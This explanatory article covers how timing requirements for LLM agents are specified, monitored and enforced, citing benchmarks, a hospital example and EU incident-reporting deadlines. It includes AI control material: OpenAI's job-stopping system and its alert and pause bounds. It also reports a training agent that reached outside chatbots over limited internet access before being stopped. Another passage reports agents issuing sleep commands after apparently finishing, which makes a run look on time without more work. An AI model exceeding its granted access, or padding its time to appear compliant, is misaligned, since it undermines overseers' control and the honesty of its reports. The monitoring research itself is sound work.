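# Specifying and enforcing deadlines for AI agents

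## What timing requirements for AI agents look like

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools, for example to query a database, send an email or issue a payment. The model writes a tool call, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the task is complete. A timing requirement limits when an agent must or may act. A customer service agent may have to answer within a day, and an agent that prepares decisions may have to hand a matter to a person early enough for that person to act on it. Engineers have dealt with timing requirements for decades in machines such as aircraft controls and pacemakers. Language-model agents now work in offices and hospitals, where most deadlines date from when people did the job.

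### Events, traces, monitors and enforcers

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into three parts: the language model, a tool runner that executes calls, and a runtime that extracts the calls from the model's text and feeds the results back. The model computes only when the runtime prompts it, so time passes toward a deadline while the model does nothing. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) adds that a model's reasoning affects the outside world only through its tool calls, and therefore attaches its rules to those calls.

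An event is something that happens at a recorded time, such as a tool call, an incoming message or an approval. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026), a study of security rules inside the Linux operating system, represents an event as a type, a set of fields and a timestamp. A refund would have the type "refund", fields for the order number and the amount, and a timestamp such as 14:05:10. A trace is the sequence of events in one run.

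A requirement can be checked only if it concerns something that leaves an event. A hospital can require a doctor to press an acknowledgement button, because the press has a timestamp, but it can't check whether the doctor has taken in the message. The same limit applies to AI agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checks only messages, tool calls and tool results, not the model's internal reasoning.

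A monitor is a program that reads the trace and reports whether a requirement is broken. An enforcer blocks, delays or causes actions so that the agent meets the requirement. Both can use the same rule. The software of Xiao and colleagues checks recorded traces, and the same checker, when placed between a running agent and its tools, allows or blocks each proposed call. How much an enforcer can do depends on the action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) distinguishes actions that an enforcer can both insert and suppress, only insert, only suppress, or only observe. Software around an agent can usually hold back an email or send one that the agent forgot, but it can't make the recipient reply.

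### Five forms of timing requirement

The clock for a timing requirement starts at an event called the trigger. If the requirement obliges the agent to do something, the event that fulfils the obligation and stops the clock is called the discharge. The deadline is the latest time the discharge can occur without a breach. A minimum delay is the time that must pass after a trigger before the agent may take some action. A window is an interval with both an earliest and a latest time. Five forms of timing requirement are common, and each has everyday examples.

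| Form | Everyday case | Trigger | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond by a deadline | A shop answers a complaint within two days | The complaint arrives | Two days pass without an answer |
| Wait a minimum time | A patient leaves four hours between doses of a painkiller | The first dose | The patient takes the next dose too early |
| Act inside a window | A patient has a repeat blood test six to eight weeks after starting a medicine | The treatment starts | The test comes too early, or eight weeks pass without one |
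| Do not use something that has expired | A company shares data only on consent less than 24 hours old | The customer consents | The company shares data on older consent |
| Repeat at intervals | A borrower pays the mortgage every month | Each month begins | A month ends without a payment |

An expiry rule sets a latest time, as a deadline does, but it doesn't require anyone to act. A company that never shares the data never breaks the rule. Kekatos and colleagues tested the consent rule with MonPoly, an existing monitor program, on short logs they wrote for the purpose. An export of data passed when the consent was 12 hours old and counted as a violation when it was 48 hours old. An export also passed when the user had renewed the consent 10 hours earlier. Only the newest consent matters, because renewal restarts the clock. A second complaint to the shop should not restart the clock for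 an answer, or a customer who complained every day could postpone the answer indefinitely.

An obligation may lapse at its deadline or remain in force afterward. *Meeting the Deadline*, by Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, contrasts submitting a conference paper with paying a traffic fine. Submitting the paper late has no effect, so the obligation lapses at the deadline. The fine remains due, and the missed deadline is also recorded as a violation. An agent needs to know which case applies, because after a missed deadline it should drop the first kind of task and continue with the second. For repeating duties such as rent, Dignum and colleagues treat each month's payment as a separate obligation and suggest giving each an identifier, so that a violation can be linked to a specific month. Without identifiers, an April payment could be mistaken for the missing March payment.

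### A real bound and its trigger

A timing requirement is only as informative as its trigger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes among the company's safeguards a central system for stopping models that run on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes that system, model output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The trigger is the decision, and the discharge is the end of the output. The delay arises because the computers store a job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again, as a Japanese news article explains, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

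The same article describes an incident on September 20, 2026, in which an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began looking at it three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. A time limit that starts when someone decides to stop the job covers almost none of that time.

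Other bounds have to cover the earlier steps. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together, the three bounds allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and the halt, with nearly all of it in the two steps before the decision.

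### Order and elapsed time

Many rules for agents specify only the order of actions, such as "authenticate before refunding." A deadline such as "refund within 24 hours" limits elapsed time. An agent can follow either rule while breaking the other. It can verify the customer's identity but send the refund on the third day, or send the refund within a minute without verifying the customer's identity.

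The word "temporal" in the literature covers both the order of events and clock time, which can mislead. The constraints in the paper by Kamath and colleagues concern the order of tool calls. In one of their test cases, a shop's customer asks to return a digital camera, and the policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before doing anything else. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, a safeguard that uses a second language model to judge the first, looked up the camera order straight away and disclosed its details. To detect that breach, a monitor needs the calls in sequence, with their inputs and results, but not a clock.

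Checking the 24-hour rule requires timestamps in the list, because the sequence of request, identity check and refund is the same whether the refund took an hour or a week. Kekatos and colleagues examined three public collections of recorded agent runs that researchers use to test security (AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, almost 8,000 records in all). None had real timestamps, only the order of calls, so they had to write their own logs to test rules about elapsed time. They note that timestamps would be easy to add, because the software that runs a test can read the clock whenever the agent calls a tool.

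### Why silence can break a deadline

If an agent must authenticate before refunding, it can break that rule only by issuing a refund, which an enforcer can inspect before it goes out. A requirement to refund within 24 hours is harder to enforce this way because the agent can break it by doing nothing, which leaves no call to inspect.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, makes this difference precise with two policies. The first forbids any login for at least three time units after a failed attempt. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request. Time appears in the trace as clock ticks, one per unit. An enforcer can uphold the login policy by refusing all logins after a failure until it has counted enough ticks. For the delivery policy, suppose three ticks follow a request without a delivery. The trace still complies, so the enforcer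 has no grounds to intervene, but the next tick violates the policy and the enforcer cannot block it.

Basin and colleagues proved that an enforcer that can only stop the system cannot enforce the delivery policy. Galletta built a working tool with the same limit. Its users can attach "deny" or "kill" to a rule that forbids an action, provided the system can intercept that action in advance. They can attach only an alert to a rule such as "close every file within five seconds of opening it", even if the system can intercept both the opening and the closing. Blocking doesn't help when the problem is a missing action, so enforcing a deadline requires an enforcer that can insert that action. This works only if software can perform the action.

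Some rules about order also require a later action, for example that a grant must eventually follow every request. Without a deadline, a missing grant never breaks this rule at any particular moment, because the grant may still come. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as its example of a property that no monitor can settle, since a later event can overturn any verdict, good or bad. The system of Xiao and colleagues keeps such a requirement open until the agent's session ends, and counts it as a failure only then, if it is still unmet. If the rule instead requires the grant within five time units, a monitor can detect a breach while the agent is still running, because once five units pass without a grant, no later event can undo the breach.

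### From the organisation's deadline to the agent's

Laws, contracts and internal policies mostly bind organisations. If a company promises refunds within 24 hours, it must meet that deadline whoever does the work. When a clerk issues the refunds, the company relies on the clerk's habits and on colleagues noticing if requests pile up. When an AI agent does the work, the company keeps its promise only if the agent makes the right tool call in time, so the promise becomes a requirement on the agent. Long before language models could act as agents, Dignum and colleagues described how contracts apply an organisation's rules to individual software agents. In their account, an agent's obligation begins at a definite event, such as the signing of the contract.

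The agent's deadline will often be earlier than the organisation's. If the money must arrive within 24 hours and the bank can take four hours to transfer it, the agent has at most 20 hours, and less if a manager has to approve the payment first. Someone also has to decide whose action counts. Dignum and colleagues mention an author who is supposed to write the introduction to a paper but never does, so a co-author eventually writes it. The author has failed if the duty was personal, but the obligation is met if all that mattered was having an introduction. A customer waiting for a refund will hardly care whether the agent or a clerk sent it, but if a rule requires a particular manager's approval, only that manager can give it.

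### The hospital example

Consider a hospital that uses an agent to handle critical laboratory results, meaning results so abnormal that the patient may need treatment at once. The example and all its numbers are invented, and they are no guide to clinical practice. The agent works under four rules:

1. Notify the responsible clinician within 10 minutes of the result.
2. If no acknowledgement comes within 20 minutes of the notification, escalate to the on-call senior by minute 25.
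3. Never escalate sooner than 20 minutes after a notification.
4. Some clinician has acknowledged within 45 minutes of the result.

Timing starts at the result for rules 1 and 4 and at the notification for rules 2 and 3. Rule 2 does not specify whether "minute 25" is counted from the result or the notification. The timeline that follows counts it from the notification; counting from the result would make the rule stricter.

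Suppose the result arrives at minute 0 and the agent notifies the responsible clinician at minute 6, four minutes before the first deadline. The agent must then wait until minute 26, and escalating sooner would break rule 3. If the clinician acknowledges at minute 15, the agent doesn't need to escalate, and rule 4 is satisfied as well. If the clinician hasn't acknowledged by minute 26, the agent must escalate between then and minute 31. The last deadline stays at minute 45 regardless of when the agent sent the notification, because it counts from the result.

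Rule 3 is the only one of the four that the agent can break by acting. The others can be broken just by letting too much time pass. Rule 4 also requires a clinician to act, which neither the agent nor an enforcer can do for them, so the agent can only leave the clinicians enough time. In the slowest run that the first three rules permit, the notification goes out at minute 10 and the escalation at minute 35, which leaves the on-call senior 10 minutes to respond.

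## How well agents keep time on their own

The simplest way to give an agent a deadline is to write it into the agent's instructions. Tests of how well language models handle time suggest that an instruction alone is not enough for a deadline that matters. Some models keep to a stated time far better than others. The failures have several causes, each of which needs a different remedy: the model may have no clock in view, ignore the clock it has, generate text too slowly, or act when it should wait.

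### Working for a requested time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents work for as long as a user asks. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing test suites, ranging from science questions to programming and office work on a computer, and added a sentence to each asking the agent to work for "a full" period, stated in minutes or hours. Every agent did each task in three separate runs, and the requested time usually quadrupled from one run to the next (for example, 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes). Requests ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment in which it worked, ran from the task's arrival to the end of the session. The agents could check the time with a tool, but they couldn't see or change the timer's measurement.

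The study tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in the company's agent program Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, running in that company's program Codex. The analysis covers 1,991 runs and leaves out seven in which Fable refused the task. A run counted as on time if it lasted between 95% and 105% of the requested time.

| Agent | On time | Too short | Too long | Typical deviation | Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer |
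|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times |

The typical deviation is the average factor (a geometric mean) by which runs missed the requested time. A factor of two means the run took twice or half the requested time.

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It answered one science question after about half a minute, whether asked to work for five minutes or twenty. On the longest request for each task, it stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of the requested time. The requested time had more effect when the work had no natural end. In one programming contest where the score can always improve, Fable stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10,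 40 and 150. Astra's misses were mostly small overruns on the shortest requests.

Most of the gap between Fable and Astra comes from the models rather than the programs around them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated 34 of the tasks with the two programs exchanged, and compared 98 runs for each combination of model and program. Fable was on time in five runs in Claude Code and one in Codex. Astra was on time in 60 runs in Codex and 26 in Claude Code, so a result for one setup may not hold in another.

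A run can also end on time without the agent having used the time. Of 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, 14 included a command to sleep after the agent appeared to have finished. In another 74, the agent went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Extra time seldom improved the result. For nearly two-thirds of the tasks, each agent scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest.

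These figures come from one run per request, one wording of the instruction, and models set to their maximum reasoning effort. A different wording could give different results.

### A requested duration is not a deadline

Following a requested duration is a different skill from meeting a deadline. An agent that works for two minutes when asked to work for twenty has not followed the request, but it would have met a twenty-minute deadline. A 22-minute run follows the request, because it lasts the full twenty minutes, but it would miss that deadline. The 34% of Astra's runs that lasted too long are therefore not missed deadlines, and *AgentTime* does not report a rate of missed deadlines for any agent.

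A request for a full twenty minutes is closer to a minimum delay. Astra did well by that standard, with 97% of its runs lasting at least 95% of the requested time, compared with 87% of Sol's and 45% of Fable's. If a user wants an hour of work, an agent that sleeps for part of the hour does less than was requested. But a sleep command is a reasonable way for the hospital agent to wait the required 20 minutes after notifying a clinician before it may escalate.

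*AgentTime* measures whether an agent adjusts its behaviour to a stated time at all. An agent needs that ability to meet deadlines too, and Fable showed little of it outside open-ended work.

### No clock in view

A language model has no internal clock. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model learns how long tasks take people from its training data, and it can read the current time if software puts a timestamp in its input. It has no access to its own generation speed, which depends on the hardware and the network, or to the time elapsed since it began.

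Models are bad at estimating their own running times. Garikaparthi asked GPT-5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, how long they would need for each of 68 short tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was almost four times. On six longer tasks with tools, the estimates were off by a factor of five to ten. When asked afterward about some work that had taken ten minutes, GPT-4o estimated that it had taken 30 seconds.

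The newer models in *AgentTime* also forecast their own running times poorly. They were typically off by a factor of between 2.6 (Fable) and 3.8 (Sol), and most of their forecasts were too high. An agent that overestimates its running time will tend to hand work over early, which is safer than missing a deadline, but it may also give up a task it could have finished.

The models did much better at estimating how long a finished run had taken, provided they could read the session log. Sol's estimates were then typically within about 7%. The models' accuracy came largely from clock readings in the log. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the timestamps and other time cues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6.

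The lack of a clock also affects what agents decide. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate, negotiate a job contract without a clock. The agents had four, five or six minutes to agree on matters such as salary, vacation and start date. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at ordinary speed. The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a version of the GPT-5.1 model that OpenAI introduced in November 2025.

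When the agents were told only the total time at the start, they closed 12 of 300 deals. When every message also showed the seconds left, they closed 97 of 300. The offers were about equally good in both groups, but agents were more willing to accept them when they could see the time left, accepting 4.5% of offers compared with 0.6% when they couldn't.

The same model closed between 98% and 100% of its deals when the time limit was replaced with a limit of five to nine messages, so poor bargaining skills do not explain the failures. An agent can count the messages in its input but not the seconds that pass. The comparison is not exact, because a long message counts the same as a short one under a message limit.

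One possible explanation is that the agents forgot a deadline mentioned only once. In May 2026 Sehgal and colleagues tested this by repeating the total time, but not the time left, in every message. They ran 300 negotiations for each model and condition.

| Model | Deals closed with total time given once | With total time repeated in every message | With time left shown in every message |
|---|---|---|---|
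| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 16% | 28% |

Repeating the deadline helped two of the models a little and did not help GPT-5-mini. Showing the time left worked better for all three, so a developer can expect more from giving an agent a clock than from repeating the deadline in its instructions.

In another test, the researchers told the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. This raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7% to 35.7%, above the 23.7% it reached in the same batch when it was shown the remaining time. GPT-4.1 improved less than it did with a countdown, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than with no help. The effect of telling a model to keep track of time can therefore vary even among models from the same company.

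The benefit of a countdown was statistically clear in only five of ten combinations of model and reasoning setting. Some of the other combinations closed so few deals under any condition that the test revealed little about how they handled time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, never closed more than 4% of its deals.

### A clock in view but not used

A model may have the time in its input and still make the wrong decision. Sehgal and colleagues found a sign of this when they replaced the countdown of seconds with a short message in every turn that the deadline was approaching and the agents should act with urgency. The message contained no information about the time, but unlike the countdown it included an instruction, and the agents closed more deals with it.

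However, constantly urging them to hurry would be a poor remedy for most agents. The message would be just as strong at the start of a task as at the end, and it could push the hospital agent to escalate before the 20 minutes are over. If software can compare the time left with a threshold, it can add the message only when time is short.

The problem is clearer when an agent must decide whether to reuse old information. A stock price from an hour ago needs a new lookup, but the radius of the Earth does not. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a test built from 1,864 conversations in which an agent has already looked something up and the user then asks a question about it. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should look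 the information up again or answer directly. The researchers compared 18 models with these judgments on the 3,016 cases where the judges were confident.

The score is the average of two accuracy rates, one for cases that needed a new lookup and one for cases that didn't, so guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, models had no way to know how long the gap was, and the best scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model reached 65%. Most models made more lookups when they saw timestamps, including when the judges thought a lookup was unnecessary.

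The written reasoning of six Qwen3 models suggests why. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts mentioned a timestamp, although the conversations included them. A general reminder that time may have passed had little effect. Examples of when to look something up again helped two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Cheng and colleagues also trained some models further on part of the test's own conversations. All of these models improved greatly, but they were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

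Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, also found that training works when the task is narrow. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to choose actions such as refreshing stored data or waiting for a job to finish. Its choices were correct in 55.1% of cases when it had no information about the elapsed time, and in 98.9% when the elapsed time was in its input. A variant that received the time through a channel separate from the text reached 93% on the standard test but only about 51% on a type of rule that was missing from its training, so a model that has learned to apply some timing rules may not apply a new one.

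An agent can also read the clock correctly but start counting at the wrong moment. In one run in *AgentTime*, Fable had 75 seconds for a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the time, wrongly treated that check as the trigger for the 75 seconds, and answered after 15 minutes. The hospital agent has ten minutes to notify the clinician. If it spent the first four minutes reasoning and only then began to count, it could send the notification at minute 14 and still be on time by its own count. Software can prevent this error by recording when the result arrived and giving the agent the deadline as a time of day.

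### Slow generation

A clock doesn't help an agent whose next step takes longer than the time it has left. In the negotiations, with the time left on display, the open model Qwen3-8B closed 31.7% of its deals with its reasoning mode off and 3.0% with it on. With reasoning on, it produced about 2,500 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning for each message, so the time ran out after very few turns. GPT-5 had the same problem, sending only about two and a half messages per negotiation, so its low score is weak evidence of whether it understood the deadline.

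An agent's speed can also change when its model stays the same. When Astra ran in Claude Code, its requests went through an outside provider and the median step took 25 seconds, so three steps at that pace would use up a requested 75 seconds. In a separate check on 20 runs, switching to that provider, with nothing else changed, reduced the number of on-time runs from 12 to 7. An agent that meets short deadlines when tested on a quiet day may miss them when the service is busy.

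Rewording the instructions will not solve this problem unless the new wording makes the model reason less. A developer can choose a faster model, limit the reasoning before an urgent step, or start the task earlier. The developer can also prepare a fallback action that software can run in the last moments before a deadline, without waiting for the model. In the hospital example, this could be a standard message with the patient's name and the test result.

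### A bias towards acting

Some requirements call for waiting, and agents often act too soon. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on things that other computer systems issue with a time limit, such as download links and login tokens. Its 33 tasks run on a simulated clock, so network delays don't affect the result. In one example, an agent has three links, valid for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. All three downloads succeed if the agent starts with the link that expires first. If it leaves that link until last, the link expires during the first two downloads, which take 16 seconds.

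Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 38 models tested, succeeding in 77.8% of its runs. That figure partly reflects copying accuracy, because many of the tasks also require the agent to copy long strings of characters exactly. A few tasks concern timing alone, and Wang and colleagues report results on them for seven leading commercial models, with three runs per model on each task. The models waited correctly through a service's scheduled maintenance in 20 of 21 runs, but they succeeded in only one of 21 on a task about how long to wait before repeating a failed request. On another task, where a service limits how many requests it accepts in a given period, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed every time because they kept retrying, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time.

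Telling the model what had gone wrong did not fix its timing errors. Wang and colleagues repeated 42 failed runs of GPT-5.1, with and without a hint that named the error. Nine of those runs had originally failed because the model used something that had expired, and two of the nine succeeded on the second attempt, with or without the hint. These numbers are small, but it is plausible that the hint gives an agent no useful next step when it is already too late. For such failures, Wang and colleagues recommend changing the surrounding software, which could provide machine-readable expiry times and enforce a pause between attempts.

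A bias towards acting could also lead an agent to go ahead after a deadline has passed, though the evidence for this is weak. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (Marín, 2025) tested eight small models, with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, on eight yes-or-no questions. In one, a chemical spill requires a response team within 20 minutes, the alert went out 25 minutes ago, and the model must say whether the team can still arrive in time. Two of the models answered yes to every question.

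The test has eight questions, so each answer changes a model's score by 12.5 percentage points. Three models with perfect scores lost between 25 and 62.5 points when Marín changed the question format. One reported score, 45.5%, does not match any whole number of correct answers out of eight. The study is a reason to test for this bias, but it can't show how common the bias is in the much larger models that companies now use as agents.

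An instruction such as "wait 20 minutes" is vulnerable to this bias because the model can ignore it. An enforcer can help by holding back a call that comes too early.

### Choosing between an instruction, a clock and outside enforcement

Writing the deadline into the instructions takes almost no effort and is worth doing, but it is enough on its own only if a missed deadline does little harm. For example, an agent might be asked to finish a draft by noon for a colleague who won't read it until the evening. A time of day, such as "by 14:12", is probably safer than a duration, such as "within ten minutes", because the agent doesn't need to know when the ten minutes began. None of these studies compared the two wordings directly.

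The next step is for software to add the current time and the time left to every input, so that the model doesn't have to check the time or do the subtraction. This produced the clearest gains in the negotiations, but more than two-thirds of GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deals still failed. The effect varied so much between models that a developer needs to measure it on the model the agent will use, and again after changing models.

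A clock in the input also has no effect while the model is idle between prompts. Suppose the hospital agent notifies a clinician at minute 6 and ends its turn. If nobody replies, the agent has to escalate between minutes 26 and 31, but neither an instruction nor a timestamp will start a new turn. The agent could run a sleep command instead of ending its turn, as Astra did in some of its runs, but the model may not see an acknowledgement that arrives at minute 15 until that command ends.

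If a missed deadline could do serious harm, software outside the model should keep the time. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend this because they consider ordinary code more transparent and more reliable for simple deadline checks, even though their own trained model scored 98.9%. At that accuracy, a model would still make about eleven wrong choices in every thousand.

The hospital's four rules are simple to check by comparing timestamps. Ordinary code can record when the result arrived, wake the agent at the right minute, hold back an escalation that comes too early, and send a standard notification if the model is too slow. The model can do work that is harder to code, such as summarising the patient's earlier results for the clinician.

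## Turning a written rule into a precise timing requirement

Before code can enforce a rule such as "notify the responsible clinician within 10 minutes of the result", someone has to decide which timestamps to compare. A nurse fills in the details from experience, but a programmer has to choose whether the ten minutes begin when the analyser finishes the test, when the laboratory releases the result, or when the agent receives it. If these moments are several minutes apart, the choice can determine whether the agent met the deadline.

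### A legal deadline as an example

Laws leave similar questions open. Article 73 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, rather than the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The report goes to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises such products.

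Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider generally has at most 15 days to report an incident, counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of it. The limit is ten days if a person has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a widespread infringement, meaning one that affects people in several member states. A provider could use an agent to watch for incidents, draft the report and submit it.

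A legal deadline also has a date from which it applies. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. An amendment of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The amendment did not postpone Article 73, but the article has little to apply to until those rules start, so the worked example here takes place in January 2028.

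### Which event starts the clock

A deadline can run from when something happens, when someone detects it, or when the person who has to act learns of it. Suppose a recruitment system has been rejecting applicants of one ethnic group since the autumn. A monitoring agent at the provider finds the pattern at 16:10 on Friday 14 January 2028, and a compliance officer reads the agent's alert at 09:00 on Monday.

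The Article 73 deadline runs from when the company becomes aware, so the autumn is irrelevant. But no timestamp records that moment, and the article does not settle whether a company is aware of something that only its software has found. The cautious choice is to count from the agent's alert on Friday, because otherwise a company could gain time by leaving alerts unread.

The words "or, where applicable, the deployer" create another difficulty, because the provider's time limit may start running when only the deployer knows of the incident. Deployers must inform the provider immediately, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer's awareness starts the time limit, a day may pass before the provider hears of the incident, which is half of a two-day limit. The draft is inconsistent about whose awareness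 counts. It mentions only the provider's when it restates the 15-day limit, but a passage on the two-day limit refers to the provider or deployer. A specifier can store the times at which the provider and the deployer each became aware, and count from the earlier one.

The 15 days are also only a maximum. The report is due "immediately after the provider has established a causal link" between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If the provider establishes the link on day 3, an agent that schedules the report for day 15 breaks the rule. A program can't check "immediately", so someone has to replace it with a number. The Commission's draft allows deployers 24 hours, which would be a reasonable starting point.

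Sometimes the trigger is an earlier action by the agent. Under NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due one month after the organisation submits the notification, so if an agent submits the notification a day early, the final report is due about a day earlier. The same applies to the hospital's rules 2 and 3.

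If the triggering action takes time, the specifier must also choose whether to count the deadline from its start or its end. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), which gives software agents a formal way to weigh their duties, counts each deadline from the end of the action.

### What counts as done

Suppose a message is due by noon. The agent sends it at 11:58, it reaches the recipient's phone at 12:01, and the recipient confirms receipt at 12:20. The agent has met the deadline if sending counts, but missed it if delivery or confirmation counts.

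If the agent only has to send the message, the recipient bears the risk of a slow or broken connection, but if acknowledgement is also required, the agent can fail because someone else doesn't reply. It often helps to split the requirement in two, as the hospital does with rule 1 for the notification and rule 4 for the acknowledgement. For actions that take a while, *Practical Reasoning with Norms* offers a similar choice: an obligation can require the agent only to start the action before the deadline, or to finish it by then as well.

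Article 73 requires the provider to make the report in time but does not specify whether sending it is enough. The wording is clearer for the authority's response, which is due within seven days from the date the authority received the notification. An agent should therefore treat the report as made only when the authority's system confirms receipt.

Article 73 lets a provider submit an incomplete initial report, followed by a complete one, if that is necessary to be on time. The two reports are best written as separate obligations. The initial report meets the 15-day deadline, but the article sets no deadline for the complete report, so the company needs to set one.

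The same option helps if nobody yet knows which limit applies. A disruption of critical infrastructure falls under the two-day limit only if it is irreversible, which may still be unclear after two days. The European Commission's draft recommends an initial report in that case. An agent should therefore start the two-day timer even if it is not yet certain that the limit applies.

### Calendar, time zone and the last instant

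"Two days" can mean 48 hours, two calendar days or two working days. The Council's *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets general rules for counting time periods in EU law. Counting starts the day after the triggering event and includes weekends and public holidays. If the last day falls on a weekend or public holiday, the period runs to the end of the next working day. Any period of two days or more must include at least two working days.

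These rules make a large difference to the deadlines for the incident discovered at 16:10 on Friday 14 January. For each of Article 73's limits, the table compares the deadline under these rules with one counted in simple 24-hour days, assuming no public holidays.

| Limit | Simple 24-hour days | Under the 1971 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | Sunday 16 January, 16:10 | End of Tuesday 18 January |
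| Ten days | Monday 24 January, 16:10 | End of Monday 24 January |
| 15 days | Saturday 29 January, 16:10 | End of Monday 31 January |

The two-day limit more than doubles. Saturday and Sunday are days one and two, so the end moves to Monday. The period would then include only one working day, so it must run through Tuesday to include a second.

A lawyer would need to determine whether the regulation covers the AI Act. The regulation's first article names acts of the Council or the Commission, but Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act together. Until then, the agent can work to the earlier times in the middle column, which are safe whether or not the regulation applies.

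Periods measured in hours follow different rules. The hour in which the event occurs does not count, so a 24-hour period that starts with an event at 16:10 on Friday runs from 17:00 that day to 17:00 on Saturday. The weekend does not extend it. A 72-hour period would end at 17:00 on Monday without including a full working day. It is unclear from the regulation whether 72 hours is a period "of two days or more", which would have to include two working days.

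A deadline at the end of a day also needs a time zone. When the day ends in Helsinki, it is still 22:00 in Lisbon. Under the regulation, the public holidays that count are those of the place where the action is due, and the person writing the requirement could reasonably use midnight in that place too. The agent then needs a calendar for each country where it may have to report.

For short deadlines, daylight saving time is the greater danger. Suppose the hospital releases a result at 02:55, five minutes before the clocks go back from 03:00 to 02:00 in October, and the agent notifies the clinician eight minutes later. The local clock then shows 02:03, so a program that subtracts local times would place the notification 52 minutes before the result. Timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) avoid this error because UTC has no daylight saving time.

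A timing requirement also has to specify whether the last instant counts as on time. Under the 1971 regulation, a period ends when the last hour of its last day expires, so a report at 23:59 is on time. The hospital has to decide whether a notification after exactly ten minutes is on time, and whether its timestamps are precise enough to tell. Rules that share a boundary also have to be consistent there. The hospital's rules 2 and 3 meet 20 minutes after the notification, and if the clinician acknowledges at exactly that moment, the agent could both accept the acknowledgement and escalate. The hospital can avoid this by counting that acknowledgement as on time and having the agent process it first.

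### One clock per case, and who may change it

Each incident needs an identifier so that it can have its own clock. Under Article 73, the provider reports to the authority of each member state where the incident occurred, so an incident in two countries needs two clocks, each stopped by the report to that country's authority. A further alert about the same incident should not restart either clock.

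It can be hard to decide what counts as one case. If a faulty recruitment system rejects 300 applicants, that could be one incident or 300. A case can also change after its time limit starts. Suppose an AI system contributes to a patient's serious injury, and the patient dies 12 days after the provider learns of the injury. A death must be reported within ten days of the provider becoming aware of "the serious incident". If that means the injury, the deadline passed two days before the death, but if the death is a new incident, the provider has ten days from learning of the death. The agent can largely avoid this problem by reporting the injury early.

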